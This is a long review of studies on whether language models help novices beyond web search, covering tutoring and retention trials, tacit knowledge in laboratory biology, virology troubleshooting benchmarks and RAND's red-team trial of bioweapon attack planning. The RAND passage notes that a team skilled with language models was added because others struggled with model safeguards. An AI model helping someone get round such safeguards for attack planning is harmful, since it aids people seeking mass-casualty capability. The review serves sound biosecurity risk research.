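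A bigger problem is that only about 15 people did the task, too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The average also hides differences between parts of the task. The group with models did significantly better on one part, while the internet-only group did better on three. Most importantly, nobody attempted the task without the paper. To test whether a model helps by finding the paper, researchers would need to compare people with and without a model, both when they have the paper and when they don't. If the model helped only those who lacked the paper, finding it would be the likely reason.

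Other results from the study fit the explanation less well. Among participants with models, 35% chose explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, and 25% chose finding information. In an automated analysis of participants' written responses, the share showing correction of a major error was 37 percentage points higher with models, while the share listing resources was only 16 points higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correcting errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does. Finding the right paper may have mattered a great deal on this one task without being the main benefit elsewhere.

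### Errors in an assembled answer

Models sometimes cite sources that do not exist. An invented paper wastes a novice's time, but a search for its title usually exposes it. It is harder to notice when a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Spatharioti and colleagues mention this problem in their review of earlier work. To check this, the reader has to open the source and understand it, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

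A model can also merge instructions that do not belong together. For the damp wall, it might combine lime plaster from a guide to old houses with waterproof paint from a guide to new ones. Each instruction is sound in its original setting, but the paint would seal in the moisture that the lime was meant to let out. The owner would see a single plan, without the change of author or website that might have made them notice the mismatch.

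To test this kind of mix-up, Spatharioti and colleagues included a car in the final pair whose cargo space the model tended to report with the rear seats up, although the task called for the figure with the seats down. In that comparison, 47% of people using the model chose the right car, compared with 93% of people using the search engine. Of the 30 people who asked the model a single question, 23 accepted a wrong answer, most of them after pasting in the task's instructions. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got correct figures and chose correctly. Afterwards, the model and search groups rated their tools as about equally reliable.

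GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a current one would probably get the cars right, but how people respond to such errors may change more slowly. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the numbers that the model had generated with low confidence. Accuracy on the difficult pair rose from 26% to between 53% and 58%, largely because more people asked a follow-up question.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A plan for the 1900 bedroom might leave out testing the old paint for lead before sanding it, and an owner who has never heard of lead paint will not notice. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, raters compared models' answers with those in published medical evidence reviews and scored the match at 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models gave more general background, while the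 reviews answered the specific question with more nuance. An expert would notice the difference, but a novice may prefer the general answer because it is easier to read.

Access to a search engine does not reliably help people spot a chatbot's wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, and made half of the answers wrong. Participants could check other sources, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. How much they checked ranged from every answer to none, and depended more on how far they already trusted chatbots than on the particular answer. People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not.

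A second model was a good check in that experiment because the researchers had planted the errors, so another model was unlikely to repeat them. It may be a poor check for omissions. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared how experts and models summarised the important methods in biomedical papers. Different experts tended to pick out different points, whereas the models often picked the same ones. If several models leave out the same step, a novice won't find the omission by comparing their answers.

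## Explaining jargon and filling gaps in background knowledge

A novice who has found the right document may still need a model to explain it. But an explanation can help someone complete a task without teaching them much. A model may therefore look very useful in an experiment that tests people while they can use it, and harmful in one that tests them after they lose access.

### Fitting an explanation to the reader

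A textbook writer has to guess what readers already know. Readers who know less get lost, and the text can't adjust to help them. A language model has only the conversation as evidence of what a user knows, but it generates each reply from everything the user has written so far, so the wording of a question, and any mistakes in it, can change the answer.

Suppose someone who has never baked finds a bread formula that lists flour at 100%, water at 70% and salt at 2%. The figures add up to 172%, so the newcomer asks a model what they are percentages of. The newcomer probably understands percentages but not the bakers' convention, so a good reply explains that each figure is a percentage of the flour's weight. For example, 500 grams of flour takes 350 grams of water and 10 grams of salt. The newcomer might then ask why bakers don't just list grams. The model can answer that percentages make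 it easy to scale a recipe up or compare how wet two doughs are. A good bread book covers all of this too, but the newcomer would have to find the right chapter, and it might not answer both questions.

It is harder to help newcomers who don't know what to ask. Suppose the newcomer has measuring cups but no scales, and asks only what 70% of a cup is. The correct answer is 0.7 of a cup, but using that much water per cup of flour will ruin the bread. A cup of water weighs about twice as much as a cup of flour, so the water would weigh about 135% as much as the flour, and the dough would pour like batter. A model given only the question will probably just do the arithmetic. If the newcomer pastes in the whole recipe and mentions the cups, the model can point out, without being asked, that the percentages refer to weight.

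The quality of an explanation depends on how much users reveal about what they are doing and what they don't know. They may reveal more to a model than to a person. *Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions* compares learners' questions to a chatbot and to a human tutor, and suggests that learners may be less hesitant to admit gaps in their knowledge to the chatbot. But someone who wants to hide the purpose of a project has to leave out some details, which should make the explanations less useful.

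### A teacher, an AI tutor and a search engine

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge compared three kinds of help in a trial published in November 2026. Students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college worked on eight maths questions. *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes the questions as deliberately harder than the students' A-level course. Ennion and McLellan randomly gave each student a human teacher, a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The teacher and the AI tutor gave hints instead of answers.

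张 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, that the analysis covered 149 students' answers and 154 questionnaires. Students with a teacher solved the most problems but reported putting in less effort than those with the AI tutor. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group said they felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group. Ennion interprets the results to mean that the AI tutor helped students keep going, while the teacher was better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them.

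The teacher's advantage matters less for uplift than the comparison with search, because a person working from public information usually has no teacher. The difference in stress between the AI and search groups favors the AI tutor, but it amounts to about six students and could easily be chance. The trial took place at one college, in two 20-minute rounds. Its tutor only gave hints, so it may have helped less with immediate answers than an ordinary chatbot would. Ennion and McLellan also did not test the students later without help, so the trial does not show what the students learned.

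### Better work, weaker memory

Assisted performance is what a person can do while using a model, and retained skill is what the person can still do after losing access to the model. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, measured assisted performance and something close to retained skill in an experiment at the University of New South Wales. They gave 59 computer science students half an hour to solve three introductory programming problems in C. One group had ChatGPT-4.5 and no search engine, while the other had Google with its AI features disabled. Among the 55 students in the analysis, those with ChatGPT scored 89% and those with Google scored 69%.

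The students then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same questions 48 hours later. The ChatGPT group scored 41% the first time and 39% the second, compared with 53% and 52% for the Google group. The gap barely changed, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less during the session rather than forgotten it faster, perhaps because they spent only 16 minutes on the problems on average, compared with 24 minutes for the Google group. The experiment can't separate the effects of spending less time with the material and thinking about it less.

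Fifteen of the 29 students pasted the instructions or starter code into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Several of those who lost marks had not given ChatGPT the full instructions or the starter code. One student asked for hints instead of solutions, but the conversation kept repeating itself and the student ran out of time on the second problem.

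The quiz is a rough measure of retained skill. Some questions covered general programming concepts, but others were about details of the students' own solutions, including a line of code they had submitted. A programmer who can't quote a line may still be able to write it again, and no one in the experiment had to solve a new problem without help. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with novice programmers in which AI help improved performance but had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later. So the loss of memory is less well established than the gain in performance.

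A much larger trial by researchers at Bocconi University, OpenAI and elsewhere measured only assisted performance. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, asked 1,053 first-year students to write up to 180 words of advice on selling university merchandise to alumni. Each class had GPT-4o, a short course in causal reasoning, both, or neither. Graders scored each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from. Students with neither scored about 2.1, and access to GPT-4o raised the score by almost 0.9 points.

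GPT-4o also moved the students' advice closer to that of three experts: a marketing professor, a manager of the merchandise shop and a knowledgeable alumnus. The researchers measured this with software that compares the meanings of texts. Part of the improvement in the graders' scores came from clearer and fuller writing, but about 0.36 points remained after the researchers allowed for style, coherence and the number and variety of ideas, which suggests that the advice itself improved too.

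The course in causal reasoning had nearly the opposite effect. Students more often explained why an idea should work and when it might fail, but their scores did not rise. Scores therefore don't reliably show whether students have learned. Asirvatham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the students with GPT-4o acquired knowledge or merely obtained better output. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) also warns that polished answers reveal less about what a student understands.

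Several features of the trial limit what we can conclude from it about uplift. The researchers compared access to ChatGPT with no access, so the result does not measure uplift over web search. They assigned whole classes to each condition, and 13 classes provide much less independent evidence than 1,053 separately assigned students would. The marking scheme also favored conventional marketing tactics, which language models readily suggest. Unusual advice scored lower, even though some of it may have been good.

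### What happens when people lose the model

To measure retained skill directly, researchers have to take the model away and set new problems. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other practised without AI. The model already had the problems and their solutions, so a participant could simply type "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the model without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve alone.

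| Experiment | Solved after practising with AI | Solved after practising without AI | Skipped after practising with AI | Skipped after practising without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had practised with AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although that difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

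The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues removed people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The difference between the groups fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is a better estimate of the effect.

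The harm also seems to depend on how people used the model. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the model, so these two groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores had been similar before the practice began. This suggests that people lose skill when they skip the practice, and that explanations do little harm.

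The experiments tested people immediately after a short session, so they do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use. Participants also had little reason to persist, because they earned a few dollars however many problems they solved and the researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Someone who skips a fraction problem under those conditions might work much harder on a project they care about. The comparison group had neither AI nor a search engine, so the experiments measure how much worse people do after practising with AI than after practising alone.

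### Tutoring that improves retained skill

Other experiments have found that people learn more with a model. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students an economics text to study for an exam that paid for good results. Some had only the text, while others also had a tutor based on GPT-4, either from the start or after a period of reading alone. The tutor improved learning without reducing how much effort students put into reading. Because all the students had the same text, this is a fairly direct test of whether a model adds something to a textbook.

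*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a Harvard trial in which college students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from a class built around active exercises. The class was a demanding comparison, but the tutor's designers had thought carefully about how it should teach, and a person using an ordinary chatbot doesn't get the benefit of that work.

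*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students (2025)* describes a trial with 165 pupils at UK secondary schools. Pupils who needed help with maths got either a fixed hint or a text chat. In the chats, the researchers randomly connected them to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, whose messages a human tutor checked. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had chatted with a human tutor alone. Eedi, the company whose learning platform hosted the trial, suggests that the model asked questions, whereas human tutors tended to fix the error quickly, but it says the trial isn't definitive.

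The human supervision makes it harder to apply this result to someone using a model alone. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, tutors approved about three-quarters of the model's messages with little or no editing. But No More Marking points out that they edited out the model's errors. The trial therefore can't show how those errors would have affected pupils. A novice working alone would have to notice the errors themselves.

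The benefit can also depend on how students use a model. In a randomised experiment, Reyes found that a week later, students who had used AI still showed learning gains and wrote better essays without it. These gains were larger among students who had used AI to explain concepts. Students who had used it to write text for them produced better essays at first, but that improvement disappeared when they lost access. Students with AI also spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching, which may explain part of the benefit.

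A chatbot's design can affect how much users remember, even on a very short task. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots (2026)* tested chatbots with features that slow the user down. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who wrote a short text alone scored 0.88 for remembering it, while people who wrote with ordinary ChatGPT scored 0.38. The best of the modified chatbots raised the score to about 0.78. Writing with it took almost twice as long as with ChatGPT, and longer than writing alone, so someone who only wants the finished text has no reason to choose it.

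Not every AI tutor improves learning. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one tool that may have helped struggling pupils with maths and another that reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades. FutureEd reports on a 50-minute session in which AI support helped mainly with the easiest fraction questions, which were most like those the students had practised. Stanford SCALE concludes that AI-led tutoring may be useful as extra practice but doesn't yet have the evidence that supports live human tutoring. Together, the experiments show that models can help people gain skills they retain, but people who use them mainly to get answers may not benefit.

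### When retained skill matters

A model can provide uplift even if its users learn little, because someone who keeps the model throughout a project only needs to perform well with its help. In the New South Wales experiment, ChatGPT users wrote programs that passed more tests, and those programs would run just as well if the users forgot the code. The uplift on that task is the 20-point difference in coding scores, regardless of how much the users recalled.

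The skill people retain matters if they lose access to the model before finishing a project. They would then have to continue with what they had learned, which might be less than they would have learned by searching the web. How often this would happen depends on whether anyone can withdraw access to the model.

Understanding can also matter while people still have the model, because they need some to catch its errors. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gives wrong advice on each step 5% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, a user who catches none of them succeeds 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). A user who catches half of them succeeds 60% of the time, and one who catches nine in ten succeeds 90% of the time. On a long task, a person's own knowledge can therefore more than double their chance of success with the same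 model.

More accurate models reduce the value of that knowledge. If the model is wrong on only 1% of the steps, the same three users succeed 82%, 90% and 98% of the time. The user who catches nothing gains most from the better model, without having learned anything more. But this calculation holds only if users ask the right questions. A baker who still thinks the percentages refer to cups could get an accurate answer to every question and make batter instead of dough.

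## Troubleshooting, and knowledge that is hard to write down

A baker who understands a recipe can still bake a flat, dense loaf. A language model can suggest what went wrong from a description or photograph of that loaf, but how much it helps depends partly on the user, who has to notice the problem, report it and act on the answer.

### The troubleshooting loop

Troubleshooting with a model is a loop. The user notices a failure and describes or photographs it. The model suggests possible causes, the user tests one and reports the result, and the model revises its list. A friend who bakes would help in much the same way, but a friend in the kitchen would also see that the dough had been rising on a cold windowsill.

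The loop can't start until the user notices the failure. An unrisen loaf is obvious, but a beginner who has never cut open a good home-made loaf may think a gummy centre is normal. Many failures in biology are hard to see. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, on the site Second Thoughts, describes experienced researchers who notice a slight cloudiness in a liquid, or the faint smell of a contaminated culture, before the problem is obvious. Someone in an improvised laboratory might have cultures fail for weeks without finding out why.

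The description can also be inadequate. "My bread didn't rise" could describe dough that never rose or dough that rose too long and collapsed, and the remedies are opposite. A good model will reply with a question about which happened, but a baker who left the dough overnight may not know. A photograph helps a beginner who lacks the vocabulary to describe the problem, but it shows only what the beginner chose to photograph. A picture of the crust, for example, doesn't show the temperature of the kitchen.

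Once the model has proposed some causes, the user has to test them in a sensible order. Suppose there are eight, all equally likely. Testing them one at a time takes 4.4 tests on average, and each test may use up a loaf and an afternoon. If each test can rule out half of the remaining causes, three tests are enough. Checking whether the dough doubled before baking is a test of this kind, because it separates problems with the dough from problems with the oven. Beginners often change the flour, the yeast and the oven temperature all at once. That may well produce a good loaf, but if it doesn't, they have learned very little about the cause.

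Finally, the user may report a misleading result. A baker whose dough isn't rising because the kitchen is cold might test the yeast in water that is too hot, kill it, and tell the model that the packet was dead. The model would reasonably recommend new yeast, but that wouldn't fix the problem.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Experts get through this loop faster partly because of tacit knowledge, the things they know but have never written down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the idea famous in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, also traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that buyers and sellers act on local understanding that they often can't fully put into words. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in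 Science and Technology, a safety professional applies Polanyi's term to know-how "picked up here and there" over nearly three decades.

In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and all the successful ones had been in contact with people who had a working laser. Even those people didn't always know which details made it work. Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays unspoken. These roughly match the weak, somatic and communal kinds that Sandbrink used in discussing biological misuse, and a language model is more likely to convey some kinds than others.

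Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that practitioners could write down but may think too obvious to mention. A model's training data may include some of it, in a forum post or a thesis appendix for example, or the model may be able to infer it from general principles. But some of it is specific to one lab or machine. Olvera gives the example of an incubator that runs hot in warm weather. No training text contains that fact, so the most a model can do is suggest that the user check the temperature with a separate thermometer.

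Somatic knowledge, such as how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough, is hard to put into words, but a written instruction can sometimes describe a test to use instead. Bakers stretch a small piece of dough until light shows through, and if it doesn't tear, they stop kneading. A beginner can do this on the first day. Some skills have no such substitute. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to use a pipette properly, and that how hard to press depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument.

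Video shows the speed and angle of a movement but not the pressure. Instructional videos are already part of the internet baseline, so what someone learns from them doesn't count as uplift. A model would add something by responding to what the user does, and Olvera notes that AI systems can give feedback on laboratory technique from live video. This feedback would help with the visible part of a skill and perhaps shorten the practice needed for the rest.

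Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A restaurant, for example, can make the same dish every night even though no single cook could explain everything that makes it work. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such knowledge is more than the sum of what the members know and tends to disappear when the team splits up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that an organisation's habits and structure help or hinder people in passing on know-how.

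A model trained on the writing of many specialists can supply some of what a missing colleague would have known. It is much less clear that a model can replace the working relationships through which colleagues learn of each other's changes and mistakes. Collins thought that people acquire collective knowledge only by living and working among those who have it. A large programme may depend on this knowledge, while a person working alone on a small project may need little of it.

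Computers had partly weakened this barrier before language models arrived. Revill and Jefferson argue that discussions of biological weapons often neglect tacit knowledge, but also that information and communications technology has contributed to the "partial erosion" of some aspects of it. Any erosion that comes from videos and online forums already helps the internet-only group in a trial.

### The dispute over the barrier

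Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, that safety assessments which treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They draw on a historical case in which a lone person without scientific training learned a demanding technical process from public material. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the person's notes show that success required repeated troubleshooting and choices that depended on the circumstances, not just following instructions.

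Brent and McKelvey use the case to break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, many of which a model might be able to put into words. According to the blog post, they reason that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words, so calling it tacit shows only that nobody has explained it well yet, and a model might be able to. They also asked three models from 2024 about a laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate.

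The case shows that one person could acquire the skill alone, but nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. That person also had no language model, so the case is better evidence that the barrier can be overcome than of how much a model lowers it. The conversations with the 2024 models are limited because the two researchers asked the questions themselves, and no novice then acted on the answers in a laboratory.

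SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests AI models, took a similar position in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues, object to putting basic technique and rare expertise under one name, because together they look like a single barrier that is higher than it really is. They arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

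| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills near the bottom are real barriers for novices, but they argue that the simplest route to harm requires only foundational skills, which many people have. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition. Amateurs also learn in community laboratories and at home.

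But most of those students had teachers and well-equipped laboratories, which someone working in secret would lack. The learning times are estimates based on the authors' combined experience of about 60 years, and nobody has measured them in unsupervised beginners. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute part of the low completion rate in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial to wrong advice from the models and weak prompts from the users, so that rate is not straightforward evidence that hand skill is a barrier.

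Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on the history of state programmes. A Soviet institute that had designed a biological weapon sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three additional years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no protocol works everywhere without changes, because water, equipment, supplies and local expertise differ.

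This is good evidence that documents are not enough, even for trained staff. It is weaker evidence about models, because the visiting scientists not only demonstrated skills but also answered questions about problems at the site, and a model could answer some of those questions. The factory was also part of an industrial programme, and its difficulties may have little bearing on a smaller project.

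Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without enough knowledge of a field can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to carry them out. The first claim is too strong for tasks where mistakes show up quickly. A baker who doesn't understand yeast can still try the advice and see whether the dough rises. But when a mistake stays hidden until several steps later, or each attempt takes weeks, trial and error is a poor substitute for knowledge.

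Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which beginners learn by failing repeatedly under someone who knows the work. A reader with laboratory experience commented on the essay that this exaggerates the difficulty. In the reader's experience, basic hand-eye coordination is enough for most liquids, and introductory chemistry courses already teach the sources of false readings that Olvera describes. Olvera attributes Aum Shinrikyo's failure to specialists' lack of experience with the particular steps, while the reader considers it a case of "freakish incompetence" that other groups might not repeat. A single case can't settle the matter, whether it is a group's failure or an individual's success.

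Much of the disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project needs, not how hard they are to learn. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to adapt to local conditions takes months to years, which is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. But they think the simplest route requires little of this skill, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says such assessments ignore the scaling up, testing and integration that follow the first stage. If tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, it limits what a model can add, but also how much public documents can help a novice, so it doesn't by itself support either side of the wider argument.

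Both sides expect technology to change the barrier. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed thought AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Experts must still calibrate present systems for each new workflow, so a novice can't yet use them instead of learning the work.

### Tests of troubleshooting advice

The best-known evidence that models can supply expert know-how comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it tests practical help with troubleshooting virology lab experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the questions have potential dual-use relevance but exclude explicitly hazardous material. When the test appeared in 2025, expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their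 own specialties, and the best models scored about 45%.

Later comparisons that year gave similar results. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* follows 27 models over three years. It reports that the top score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold and that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI gave several models 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, some with images. All the models scored above the average human baseline of 40% on that set.

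By December 2026, strong results on such tests had become routine. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found OpenAI's new model highly capable across its own biology benchmarks. The changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct step up.

Text-only scores don't measure how well a model interprets images, which is an important part of troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which require images, so a text-only score covers only 107. A model could do well on those and still misread a photograph of a failed experiment.

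ProtocolQA, another widely used test, starts from published laboratory procedures. Its designers change or remove a step, describe what would go wrong, and ask how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions to require short written answers, because a person with a real problem has no list of options to choose from. For comparison, it also had 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience answer the rewritten questions. In both versions, however, somebody else has already noticed the failure and described it accurately.

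OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, released in November 2026, tests models on messier evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from pictures selected for scientific papers may miss. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Ligo, an enzyme-design company, drew the benchmark's 100 tasks from real experiments. Models have to interpret images and instrument readings, find errors and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

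OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, Astra correctly identified two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong one. In another, it missed some bacterial colonies on a plate and counted some empty spots, which made its total about 12% too high. A trained person could check that count by eye, but a beginner who doesn't know what a colony looks like might accept it.

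Interpreting a result is usually easier for models than deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested five AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. (LabBench is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, the source of ProtocolQA.) Each agent received the records that existed when the laboratory chose its next step, and had to commit to a choice of its own. Reilly and colleagues then marked each choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

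GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, taking a median of five minutes per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, taking about 35 minutes. Across the five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about what something was, but 21% on those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. On 182 of the 406 criteria, all five agents failed, so asking a second model would often not have helped.

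The agents seem to have had much of the knowledge they needed. Reilly and colleagues gave Astra a one-sentence hint on each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. Each hint directed Astra to evidence it already had, and it then got all five right. In one case, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. Astra's score on that task rose from 20% to 75% after a hint to put first whichever experiment could separate a cause from a bystander.

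An expert working with the model might supply such a hint without thinking about it, while a novice would have to know what the model had overlooked. The experiment probably overstates how easily even an expert could do this, because the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and each hinted task was run only once. The marking is debatable, since another competent laboratory might have made a different choice. Gamow Labs, where Reilly and colleagues work, sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that models need more of it.

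DeepTech describes a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models controlled automated laboratories through 4,079 physical experiments. Many were simple tasks, such as mixing liquids to match a colour. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on finding good recipes in a simulation, but 16.46 with real equipment.

The testers also introduced a hidden fault in how the equipment measured out liquid. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 runs that the fault affected. Claude repeated an old recipe, saw a different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed, but it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency but attributed it to noise and never recovered. Gemini had been the best at finding recipes on the real equipment, but it did not recover in any of its three runs with the fault. The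 sample is small, but the results suggest that a model can be good at improving a working procedure without being good at diagnosing one that has stopped working.

Models have done much better in research projects run by professionals. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. In a project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, according to DeepTech, GPT-5 designed recipes for making proteins and an automated laboratory tested them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost of producing the protein was about 40% below the previous best. The model received reliable results in each round, which a struggling beginner may not be able to provide.

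These tests all measure how good a model's advice or decisions are, not what a novice would achieve with the model's help. Suppose a model finds the cause of a failure 70% of the time when the report is accurate and 20% of the time when an important detail is missing. An expert whose reports are accurate 90% of the time gets the right diagnosis 65% of the time. A novice whose reports are accurate half the time gets the right diagnosis 45% of the time. If the novice also overlooks half of the failures, the model correctly diagnoses fewer than a quarter of all failures.

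A model can narrow that gap by asking the novice for missing details. If this raised the share of accurate reports from half to nine in ten, the novice would do as well as the expert on every failure they both noticed. A test that supplies all the relevant facts at the start doesn't measure whether a model would ask for them, so it could understate the help a novice would get from a model that asks and overstate the help from one that answers too soon.

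## Trials on written tests and plans

Most trials have asked people with and without access to a language model to answer written questions or write plans. The first trials, with models from 2023, found no statistically significant benefit. Trials with models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found large benefits, although the plans still contained mistakes that would have made them fail.

### The first trials, with models from 2023

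*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial that RAND ran with the models available in the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B.

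Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers then combined the two kinds of score into one measure of viability:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

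Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams with only the internet. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A averaged 3.64 and teams with LLM B averaged 2.96, neither significantly different from the internet-only score. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

Applying the same statistical test to the 12 teams' scores gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models did not turn bad plans into workable ones, but with only 12 teams it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

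LLM A's safeguards made it refuse many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary search. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team with LLM A said that the model "just saves time" and offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. The trial measured how much two models with safeguards helped, and they might have helped more without the refusals.

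Mouton and colleagues also gave one scenario to three extra teams, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the worst in the trial. The third team knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND added this team partway through because other teams were struggling with the safety features. The team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

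The chat logs and interviews suggested that this team succeeded because it read published research carefully, not because it had the model. Its score is somewhat inflated, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. The result suggests that a model adds little for people who read the literature well, but also that some people without training in biology can read it well, which complicates the public-information argument.

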